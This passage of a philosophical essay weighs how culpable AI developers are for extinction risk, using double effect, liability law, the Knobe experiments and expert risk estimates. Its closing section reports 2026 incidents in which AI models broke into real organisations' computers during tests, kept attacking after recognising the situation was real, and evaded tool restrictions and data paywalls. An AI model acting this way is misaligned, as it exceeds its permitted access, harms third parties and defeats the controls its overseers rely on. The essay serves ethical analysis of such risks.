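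In paragraph 99 of the encyclical, Leo XIV says that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not bear responsibility for consequences. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, argues that only humans are moral and legal agents, so the burden falls on the developers, companies and governments that create these systems. He adds that they may not hide behind the complexity of a "black box". If he is right, the system is like the nurse's son, and the managers are responsible for what they set in motion. Unlike Michael, who wanted her baby to die, they would be guilty of recklessness or negligence.

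Leo and Benanti may be wrong about what machines can become. Suppose the system understood that killing people is wrong and did it anyway. *Kennedy* would still not help the managers much, because the man in that case chose to endanger himself and the victims of the plague did not. In a closer case, *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise on an island escaped in one boat and damaged another. The damaged yacht's owners claimed that the three officers supervising the boys had gone to bed and left them unsupervised. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable for the officers' carelessness, even though the boys were old enough to answer for what they had done. Two parties can both be at fault for the same harm. The laboratory's position is also worse than the officers', because it shaped the system's character, while the officers only had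 to guard the boys.

The system's hostility cannot excuse the managers if people had warned them about it, just as a zookeeper who leaves the lion's cage open cannot escape blame when the lion bites somebody. The managers would have a better excuse if they had taken due care.

Even if a machine can intend to kill, that does not mean its managers share the intention. They are responsible for building the system and releasing it.

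### The ox that had gored before

The biblical law in Exodus 21:28-29 covers an animal that kills on its own initiative. If an ox gores someone to death, the people must stone the ox, but the owner is not liable. If the ox had a habit of goring, and the owner had been warned but did not keep it in, the owner must die too. The next verse allows him to pay a ransom instead.

The owner did not want anyone to die, and the ox acted on its own. He is guilty because he knew the ox was dangerous and did not keep it in, as the law required. Nothing in the passage suggests that he could defend himself by pointing out that his neighbours also kept dangerous oxen, or that one of theirs would probably have gored the same man. For AI, keeping the ox in might mean something like the safety layers of a nuclear plant. Digital Journal's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (2026) reported that David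 Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, has called for such layers.

It is less clear what counts as a warning. AI developers have heard many general warnings, and some have signed one. They have also seen their systems misbehave. Besides the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Benton mentions Anthropic's models manipulating people on the internet. A developer could reply that a new model is a new ox, which has not gored anyone yet, and that hacking a company is very different from killing people.

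The rabbis of the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about the year 200, dealt with similar replies. Rabbi Judah held that an ox counts as forewarned once witnesses have testified against it on three days. An ox could also be forewarned about one kind of victim and not another, so the owner of an ox known for goring other oxen might owe less if it attacked a person. Those rules favour the developer. But the Mishnah treats a lion, a wolf or a bear as forewarned from the start, even if it has never hurt anyone. Rabbi Eliezer disagreed and made an exception for tamed animals, though not for snakes.

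People who disagree about advanced AI often disagree about which of these animals it resembles. A developer who thinks that training has made the system tame is taking Rabbi Eliezer's position. But the rule for oxen only works because a village can survive the first few gorings and learn from them. If a system might kill everyone the first time it gets out, its owner has to treat it as a lion until there is good evidence that it is tame, and has to collect that evidence before releasing it.

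## Does intention decide whether an act is wrong?

The strict nuclear moralists condemn the officer outright but let the laboratory's managers try to justify themselves, because only the officer aims at deaths. Many philosophers now deny that such a difference can make an act wrong. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, defended the older view that it can, but thought this had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. If the majority is right, intention affects what we should think of a person but not whether the act is permissible, and the moral difference between the officer and the managers is smaller.

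### Two bombers

Philosophers usually discuss the question by comparing two pilots. In McMahan's version, both are fighting in a just war, and each bombs a military facility next to a children's hospital. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility, which will give his side a decisive advantage, and he knows that the explosion will also kill the children. The terror bomber bombs the facility only because that is the best way to make an explosion large enough to destroy the hospital, and he expects the children's deaths to frighten the enemy government into surrendering. Both pilots make the same movements, and in both cases the children die and the pilot's side wins the war.

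Most people think the tactical bomber may drop his bombs if enough is at stake, but the terror bomber may not. Since the only difference is in the pilots' minds, it seems that intention must explain the different verdicts.

The officer and the laboratory differ in more than intention. The officer is certain to kill a great many people, while the managers will probably kill nobody but might kill everyone. A closer comparison would be two laboratories that release identical systems after identical tests, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, where the managers of the first hope for cures and the head of the second wants humanity to die out.

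### Asking the pilot what he intends

Suppose one of the pilots asks whether he may bomb the facility. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it would be a "queer performance" to reply that it depends on what he would be intending. The pilot needs to know about the target, the hospital and the state of the war, and he will not learn about them by examining his own mind.

Her argument is strongest when one person has to judge another's plans. An official who had to license the two laboratories would want to see their test results. If the first laboratory's system is too dangerous to release, its managers' love of humanity does not make it safer. Defenders of double effect can agree. As McMahan points out, people have believed that a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, but few have ever believed that a good intention can make an impermissible act permissible.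 So on either view, the managers' good intentions do not entitle them to a licence.

McMahan also replies that a person still deciding what to do usually has no settled intention to examine. A terror bomber who has already made his plan does have one, and it is not strange to tell him that he may not kill children to frighten their parents. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, also argues that Thomson's objection misunderstands double effect, which does not make permission depend on a particular person's character.

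In another of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that surely he may give it to her. McMahan answers that "may" has several senses, because we can judge an act by the facts, by the evidence available or by what the person believes. Giving her the cure is permissible judged by the facts, but judged by his own beliefs Alfred is attempting murder.

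Applying Thomson's view to AI raises a serious problem, because she thought that beliefs were as irrelevant to permissibility as intentions. If only the facts count, a laboratory that recklessly released a system did nothing impermissible if the release happened to cause no harm. To condemn the release beforehand, we have to judge it by the evidence, so whether people may act depends at least partly on what they know or could know.

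### Judging the act and judging the decision

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) tried to explain why intention seems to affect whether an act is wrong when it usually does not. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) summarises his argument that people confuse two questions. The first is whether a person may do something, which depends on whether a principle that nobody could reasonably reject would permit it. The second is whether the person took the right things into account when deciding. If I break a promise to you for selfish reasons, my act is normally wrong because I promised, while my selfishness is a fault in how I decided.

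On this account, the terror bomber decides badly but may still be doing something permissible, and so may the head of the second laboratory. Scanlon allows some exceptions, such as when a person's intentions can help us predict what they will do next. Someone who wants humanity to die out might disable the system's off switch, and that extra danger, rather than the intention itself, would give the official a good reason to refuse the second laboratory a licence.

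Scanlon supports his view with the case of a woman who rescues a man she hates. She saves him only because his heir is her political opponent and would spend the inheritance on a campaign. She cannot choose to care about the man, but she can choose to save him, and doing so is obviously permissible. Scanlon concludes that permissibility concerns what we can choose to do, not our reasons for doing it. McMahan replies that her reason is unattractive but not wrongful, since there is nothing wrong with wanting an opponent to have less money. The older view forbids acting for wrongful reasons but does not require acting for the best ones. Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, adds that it makes little sense to design moral rules around someone who cannot recognise a good reason.

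Lillehammer offers a counterexample in which I truthfully tell your friends, just to humiliate you, that you entered a talent competition and the judges threw you out in disgust. My purpose seems to be part of what I am doing, and it is hard to explain why the act is wrong without mentioning that purpose. The example shows that intention can sometimes make an act wrong. It does less to show that intention matters in killing, because the children in the hospital die whatever the pilot intends.

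### Explaining what is wrong with terror bombing

Philosophers who give up the traditional explanation need another reason to condemn the terror bomber. Scanlon says an act of war may kill noncombatants only if it brings a military advantage, kills as few of them as possible, and does not kill too many for the advantage gained. He denies that frightening civilians into surrender counts as a military advantage. Cavanaugh finds this ad hoc, since armies have attacked civilians precisely because they thought it would help them win.

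McMahan tests the proposal with a third bomber. The enemy government holds regular referendums on the war and will surrender if support falls too low. The bomber attacks a district full of the war's supporters and kills enough of them to change the result, without needing to terrify anyone. McMahan thinks Scanlon's account would have to permit this, although most people would condemn it. Scanlon could reply that killing voters is not a military advantage either, but he would then have to explain why destroying a munitions store can justify children's deaths if changing a vote to end the war at once cannot.

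Thomson suggested that large-scale terror bombing is mostly, perhaps always, unnecessary for any acceptable purpose in war, which implies it might be permissible if it worked. Jonathan Bennett, an early critic of double effect, accepted this openly. McMahan reports that Bennett thought what the terror bomber does "may be morally all right", provided he considers the cost to civilians and looks for less lethal alternatives.

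The opposite approach is to make unintended killing as hard to justify as intended killing. McMahan gives David Rodin's *Terrorism without Intention* (2004) as an example, and objects that this approach leads to pacifism in practice, because almost every modern war kills large numbers of bystanders.

People who say that a laboratory's good intentions are irrelevant must therefore judge the managers and the officer by the same standard, but they still have to decide how strict that standard should be. If they follow Bennett, the officer may defend himself in the same way as the managers, by pointing to the lives his raid will save. If they choose the stricter standard, the managers need a justification nearly as strong as the officer would. But so does anyone who builds a dam above a town, unless the stricter standard allows for how small a risk is.

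### Using people and ignoring them

Warren Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that intended harm is worse because someone who harms people by deliberately involving them in a plan makes an offensive presumption that they are available for his purposes. The terror bomber, for example, needs the children to be in the hospital, while the tactical bomber would be glad to find it empty.

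Frances Kamm, another critic of double effect, objects that the children have no right that the pilot act only for good reasons. They would die in the same way if the tactical bomber flew the mission, so nothing that happens to them gives them grounds for complaint. McMahan answers with an example in which a murderer is about to kill an innocent man. You could stop her only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you are not obliged to. The man's organs could save several other people, but the murderer may damage them, so you consider shooting the man in the head yourself.

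Shooting him makes things no worse for him, since he would die at about the same time anyway, yet it seems plainly wrong. Kamm and Thomson both think that killing is often worse than letting someone die, and McMahan points out that this difference is also a fact about what the agent does and need not affect what the victim suffers. McMahan is right that Kamm's objection would also count against a distinction she accepts. But his example shows only that facts about an agent can matter, and intention might not be one of them.

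Reibetanz (1998) raises a different problem for Quinn's explanation. A person can act for the reasons Quinn finds objectionable while doing something that seems permissible and that double effect is supposed to permit. If any act done for those reasons is wrong, Quinn's explanation implies that too many acts are wrong.

Quinn identifies a complaint that the people in the officer's city have and the laboratory's victims mostly lack, which is that they are treated as tools. This complaint is not obviously the more serious one, because a reckless manager may hardly think about the victims at all. A driver who kills a pedestrian while checking his phone has not used her for anything, but that would probably not comfort her family much.

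### If nothing is out of the question

In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) was concerned more with what happens to people who give up the distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it than with the victim's complaint. In one example, a tyrant will shoot a prisoner unless you shoot a child. She feared that if refusing counted as murdering the prisoner, no prohibition would hold. First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* quotes her conclusion that anything can then be, and usually is, justified.

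Anscombe thought pacifism had already had a similar effect by teaching people to see no difference between killing the innocent and killing anyone at all. People who would not become pacifists concluded that they could not avoid wickedness, and so, in her words, "they set no limits to it". Similarly, if critics tell AI engineers that taking any risk with human life is as bad as murder, the engineers may notice that every technology carries some risk and stop listening.

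Bennett's considerate terror bomber suggests that Anscombe was right to worry. But her argument works best for people who already believe that some acts are always wrong. Someone who doubts this can agree that the prohibitions would collapse without the distinction between intended and foreseen deaths, and give them up. Not all of her cases need that distinction, either. A person who defies the tyrant lets the prisoner die but doesn't kill him, and that difference would be enough to clear the person of murder. It can't separate the two bombers, though, because both kill.

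People can also abuse the distinction to excuse atrocities, as Anscombe's devout bomber does when he calls the deaths in the city accidental. Likewise, a manager can keep saying that he aims only at cures without ever asking whether he could get them more safely.

McMahan's case for keeping the distinction is modest. He concedes that if he were designing morality from scratch, it might not occur to him to make permissibility depend on intention. He keeps the distinction because it simply explains many firm beliefs, and does so better than the alternatives he has examined. That seems a fair reason to keep using it for cases like the two bombers, but it is a weaker reason to let the distinction decide a case as unfamiliar as human extinction, because hardly anyone has long-standing beliefs about extinction to explain.

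### The chairman and the environment

Philosophers who argue about the two bombers rely on their intuitions about what is right, so it helps to know how other people judge such cases. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story about a company chairman. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he does not care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme and the environment is harmed. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

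Eighty-two per cent of those who read about the harm said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of those who read the version in which he helped the environment said that he had done so intentionally. Yet his attitude seems the same in both stories, since he foresees the effect and does not care about it.

Knobe found the same pattern in a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill without caring what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the line of fire, 77 per cent of participants said he had put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of danger, 30 per cent said he had done so intentionally. Across the two experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

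Later studies have usually found the effect again. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a large 2018 project found a somewhat stronger effect than the original study. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) presented the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In their study, 90.5 per cent said the harm was intentional, and 7.5 per cent said the help was.

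Researchers disagree about the cause. Knobe thinks moral judgements influence whether people consider an act intentional. Others suspect people say "intentionally" because denying it would sound like making excuses for the chairman. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by asking 67 people to rank four statements, which let them blame the chairman without calling the harm intentional. About 52 per cent ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, while 21 per cent preferred the statement that he was to blame but had not harmed it intentionally. This suggests that most people who call the harm intentional believe that it was.

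Kirfel and Phillips (2022) mention another explanation, by Edouard Machery, that the chairman knowingly accepts the harm in exchange for profit, whereas the help involves no trade-off. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that any single explanation will cover everyone, because some people do not show the effect, and its strength varies with gender, migration background and having a managerial job.

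The size of a harm may also affect how intentional people judge it to be. Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde asked 32 French judges about a mayor who builds a road without caring about the environment. The judges considered the harm more intentional when animals died than when construction only disturbed them for a while. Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany in *Not as Bad as Painted?* (2020). On a seven-point scale, lay people's average intentionality rating rose from about 4.5 for the mild version to 6 for the severe one. Law students' average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.95, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out five students who thought the mild version involved no harm.

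These results suggest that the public would have little sympathy for an AI executive who said "I knew people might die, but I only cared about the profits." They may be weak evidence of how people would judge managers who do care, because the chairman knew that the harm would happen and was indifferent to it, while the laboratory's managers think disaster is unlikely and would hate it.

The results also point to a mistake that moralists could make: if we call a death intended because we already condemn the act, we cannot then use the intention to explain why we condemn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who diverts a runaway trolley from a rare wildflower onto a track where it kills a workman. He doesn't need the workman to die, and neither does someone who diverts the trolley to save five people, but we may be tempted to say that only the first man intended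 the death. A theologian can avoid this mistake by asking, as Ford does, whether the deaths help the plan to succeed.

Surveys cannot settle whether the chairman or the laboratory acted wrongly. People's answers are evidence of how they use a word and whom they blame, and they may be mistaken about both. Knobe denied that ordinary language was a "court of final appeal", even on whether a side effect is really intentional. McMahan notes that the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities had popular support, which did nothing to justify it.

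Experiments can still weaken an argument that relies on intuition by showing where the intuition comes from. The evidence here is mixed. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues ran replications of an earlier finding that people judge harm more leniently when it is a by-product. But Moschella, who defends double effect, reports the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff's view that the usual pairs of cases also differ in other ways. When everything except intention is the same, Steinhoff sees no difference in what seems permissible.

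### Murders, accidents and reckless risks

McMahan thinks intention matters to the person who acts but hardly at all to someone deciding which deaths to prevent. Suppose you can stop either 100 people from being pushed off a cliff or 101 others from stumbling off it. McMahan would save the 101, assuming the murderer will not be free to kill again. He would also choose to prevent 100 accidental deaths and one broken leg over preventing the 100 murders.

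He also imagines a commander who has good reason to destroy the facility next to the hospital. One available pilot would do it for the right reason but would probably be shot down or miss. The other is highly skilled but wants to kill the children. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, even though that pilot will act wrongly.

If this is right, a government can set intention aside when it decides which danger to deal with first. Suppose it can either stop a cult that plans to kill a hundred people or prevent the release of an AI system with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the system's expected death toll is 8,000. The government should stop the release, provided it can trust an estimate of such a small probability.

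It does not follow that the release is morally worse than the massacre. McMahan (2006), in *War, Terrorism, and the “War on Terror”*, observes that acts of war that most people consider legitimate often kill far more innocent people than terrorists have. We can still think the terrorist acts worse because we believe the soldiers had a justification, which a reckless person lacks. Suppose a man poisons his business partner, and a factory owner saves the cost of a repair by accepting a one in ten chance of a gas leak that would kill a town of 50,000. It would be odd to insist that the poisoner has done the worse thing, even though only he intends a death.

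Someone can believe in an absolute ban on murder and still think some other acts are worse, because an act that nothing can justify need not be worse than every other act. Many Catholic moralists have held that lying is always wrong but that most lies are minor sins. Driving very fast is sometimes justified, as when an ambulance does it, but speeding past a school for fun is much worse than a small lie. Murder is never minor, but recklessly putting everyone at risk could still be worse than murdering a few people, even though a good enough reason might excuse imposing that kind of risk.

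### Three verdicts on the officer and the laboratory

Under an absolute ban, the officer has no defence, even if his raid would save a million lives. The ban does not apply to the laboratory's managers, who may have a defence. If their defence fails, the ban sets no limit on how serious their wrongdoing is.

A less strict view gives intended deaths extra weight without always forbidding them. If each one counts ten times as much as an unintended death, the officer, whose raid kills a hundred thousand people, would need to save more than a million. Leaving aside any good that the raid or the release might do, the laboratory's expected toll matches the officer's at a one in 80,000 chance of extinction if all deaths count equally, and at one in 8,000 if intended deaths count ten times as much. At a 10 per cent risk, an intended death would have to count 8,000 times as much for the officer's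 act to be as bad as the laboratory's. Few people who give intended deaths extra weight would give them that much.

On a view that counts only outcomes, the officer should burn the city if doing so has better expected results than any alternative, and the same test applies to the laboratory. This view can be harsh on the managers because so many lives are at risk, but it can also be lenient. Someone who accepted Bostrom's simple model, which considers only people now alive, might approve a launch that would probably kill everyone, while someone who counted future generations might reject a risk of one in a thousand. In either case the managers' good intentions would be no defence, and the officer would have as much right as they do to argue that the expected results justified his act.

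The three views differ most sharply over what people may do to prevent extinction. Suppose a release has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the only way to stop it is to burn down the city where the laboratory is, killing a hundred thousand people. Suppose also that the planners need those deaths, because only a massacre would frighten other laboratories into stopping. The absolute ban forbids the attack. On the outcome view, the planners should carry it out unless it would start a war or otherwise make things worse. They should also carry it out if intended deaths count ten times as much as unintended ones, since the weighted toll of one million is still far below the 800 million deaths expected from the release.

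Michael Walzer proposed an exception to noncombatant immunity for a "supreme emergency". *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2004) explains that he developed it from the claim that Britain's desperate position in 1940 made it necessary to bomb German cities. John Rawls used the same exception to condemn the atomic attacks on Japan, because the United States faced no such emergency in 1945. Human extinction would be a greater emergency than the defeat of any country, so people who fear AI may find the exception attractive. But the planners might be wrong about the 10 per cent, and they would have killed a hundred thousand people because of it. If they had also decided that intention makes no difference, they would have given up the simplest reason for sparing the city.

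## How large is the risk, and how much care is being taken?

The 10 per cent risk that led the planners to consider burning a city was only an example. Estimates of the actual danger from AI range from almost nothing to near certainty. To apply either double effect or recklessness, we need evidence as well as moral argument, because we have to know roughly how likely the harm is, what the developers know about it, what good they can expect and what precautions they take.

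### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,321 of those who replied answered the main question about extinction, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

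The organisers randomly assigned other respondents slightly different questions. Among the 655 people asked only about the next 100 years, the median was again 5 per cent. Among the 661 asked about a disaster caused by human inability to control advanced AI, it was 10 per cent. This last question is closest to the laboratory's case, because the other two also cover a terrorist who uses AI to design a plague. But the answers are inconsistent, because any disaster caused by losing control of AI is also a disaster caused by AI advances, so the first cannot be more likely than the second. Mentioning loss of control probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

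Some critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers answer that their invitation did not mention risk, and that 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is a good reply to the critics, but it also shows that people could give the typical answer after hardly thinking about the subject. AI Impacts treats the forecasts as rough estimates.

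### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events a short time ahead. Its latest survey on catastrophe ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. As the Institute explains in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. It did not ask about extinction.

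The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the median was 10 per cent. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. That counts against a laboratory that hurries, since it has some control over the pace. Some of the panel were less worried about the worst outcomes because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

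A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people. A 10 per cent chance of losing that many amounts to at least 82 million expected deaths, as many as a 1 per cent chance of losing everyone. A critic of the laboratories therefore does not need to show that AI could kill everyone.

Estimates of the risk of extinction itself vary with who is asked. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend a talk on AI existential risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent, on a question much like the one in the 2023 survey.

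Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the 2023 question and got a median answer of 10 per cent. The models' answers varied much less than those of human experts. But the models were trained on much the same human writing, so their answers are far from 241 independent opinions.

The best-known recent estimate comes from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who in September 2026 put the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he also called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

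### Why the figures are weak evidence

Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate how many drivers will crash next year because millions of people have driven before. It is also impossible to learn which forecasters are good at predicting human extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward to check their predictions.

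Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, gave pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. A lawyer asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said he did not know where the widely quoted figures came from. He took the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25 per cent to be simply Acemoglu's best guess, and thought it very difficult to do better, partly because nobody understands how the systems work.

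Small changes in a question can also change the answers enormously. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people had to give a percentage. When they had to give it as one chance in some number, the median was about 750,000 times lower. The respondents probably had no settled estimate.

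*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that some people who quote a chance of "doom" mean extinction, while others mean that humanity permanently loses power. Asking only people who have studied the danger would not remove the disagreement about its size. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Perhaps people become worried as they learn more about AI safety, or perhaps worried people are more likely to learn about it.

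Doubts about the high estimates do not justify carrying on with development. If engineers cannot agree whether a bridge will hold, we do not open it to traffic. Russell thought the public would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, comparable to the danger from asteroids, and he saw nothing in what company leaders and other experts say to suggest that the real risk is anywhere near that low. Hubinger's estimate works out at about 1 per cent a year, a million times higher. Even if his estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above Russell's limit.

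### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can start by asking exactly how AI would kill everyone. GDN Online reported that Hubinger did not spell this out. Hendrycks, Critch and others have described possible routes, but nobody has seen an AI follow one in full, and describing a route in detail does not make it likely.

Earlier alarms have also proved false. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from AI experts, and the great majority predicted much slower progress than laboratory leaders, who warned that superintelligence was imminent.

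The industry may also gain from fear, since saying that a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a planned public share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that critics suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, thought some of the messages could be "PR and marketing".

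A sceptic can add that false alarms also harm people. If the danger is imaginary, people die needlessly when a useful medicine is delayed, and someone who believes in the danger might do something terrible to prevent it.

These arguments are good reasons to distrust any particular number, but weaker reasons to think the risk is negligible. A danger can be real even if the people warning about it profit from the fear. Russell works for neither Google nor OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon gave up Anthropic shares when he resigned. Axios reporters talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened. The forecasts from 2025 are also less reassuring than they were, because AI systems have since become much better at working alone, breaking into computers and speeding up AI research.

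When sceptics ask how AI would cause human extinction, the usual reply is that you can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat you. Sceptics can fairly answer that we have watched many grandmasters beat amateurs but have never observed a superintelligence.

Suppose an executive is 99 per cent sure that the sceptics are right and the risk is zero, but allows a 1 per cent chance that Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent is correct. The executive should then put the overall risk at one in a thousand. It is hard to justify giving less than a 1 per cent chance to the view of the people whose job is to make the technology safe, though we can't give that much to everyone who predicts the end of the world.

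If the sceptics are right, the charge of recklessness fails because there is no substantial risk. That would not entirely clear executives who have said they fear extinction. Either they frightened the public without believing what they said, or they believed it and went ahead anyway. In the second case, they would be as much to blame as James Malone would have been if his revolver had been empty and he hadn't known it.

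### Expected deaths

The table gives the expected deaths at three levels of risk for a world population of about 8.2 billion. For comparison, the last column uses Nick Bostrom's figure of about 170,000 deaths a day from all causes.

| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Time in which as many people die anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 8.2 million | 48 days |
| 1 per cent | 82 million | 16 months |
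| 5 per cent | 410 million | 6.6 years |

At Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, the expected toll would be 82 people a year.

The last column also helps in judging the claimed benefits. Suppose a laboratory could remove a 1 per cent risk by waiting, and that its system, if safe, would immediately end all deaths. A delay of less than about 16 months would then save more lives than it lost. Few developers promise to end all deaths. If the system would cure only cancer, which kills about ten million people a year, waiting would be better for delays of up to about eight years. If it would cure only malaria, which kills about 600,000 a year, the limit would be more than 130 years.

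These sums are much less exact than they look. The 5 per cent in the 2023 survey covers permanent disempowerment, which some people might survive, and sets no date, so some of the victims might not be born yet. Both points suggest that 410 million is too high a count of deaths among people now living. But the sums leave out all the people who would never be born if humanity died out. They also leave out benefits other than longer life, such as an end to poverty, and count the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old as equal losses. Whether the people at risk agreed to it or stood to gain anything is left out too.

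The survey figures also cover the whole future of AI, while a company is responsible for the risk it adds. If a single release contributed only a thousandth of a 5 per cent risk, it would account for 410,000 expected deaths. That is still more than four times the number of people the officer kills by burning the city, though their deaths are certain and intended.

### What company leaders have said

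The leaders of AI companies have been unusually open about the risk for people accused of recklessness. Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this and Musk's description of AI as "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". It also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Such a catastrophe need not mean extinction, but it is serious enough to support a charge of recklessness.

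The fear seems to extend beyond a few outspoken people. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on how humans can supervise very capable AI, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, wrote that if we build superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it" and that most people could die.

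Not knowing how large the risk is does not excuse taking it. A company leader could point out that the public may misread the 10 per cent figure, which, as Axios explained, can be laboratory shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. But a hunter who has no idea whether his target is a child must put down his gun, just as he must if he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is.

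A better defence is that the warnings are about future systems. A company releasing one of today's models can cite Hubinger's own view that the risk from existing models is low, so it is hard to call any release so far reckless about extinction. The defence is weaker for building the next systems. Suppose a driver knows that his brakes will fail somewhere above 100 miles an hour. At 40 he is not yet endangering anyone in that way, but if he keeps accelerating, he needs to know his speed and be willing to slow down. According to Hubinger, Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, so it must be able to tell when its systems are becoming too dangerous and be prepared to stop.

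### Tests that reached real people

In several safety tests in 2026, AI systems affected the outside world in ways the testers had not intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the test connected to the real internet.

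Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three of the cases. It discovered the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In assessing how serious the incidents were, Anthropic said that the models kept to their assigned exercises, never hid what they were doing and sometimes tried to stop. But when researchers altered one of the records to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that it was more likely to cause real harm.

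The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had similar trouble with Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

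On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added some milder cases. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It told the agencies and the White House about them, and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

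Anthropic searched 481 million records and published what it found, which a company that did not care would be unlikely to do. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new safeguard that detects a model trying to break out of a test, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. These are real precautions and should count in the company's favour.

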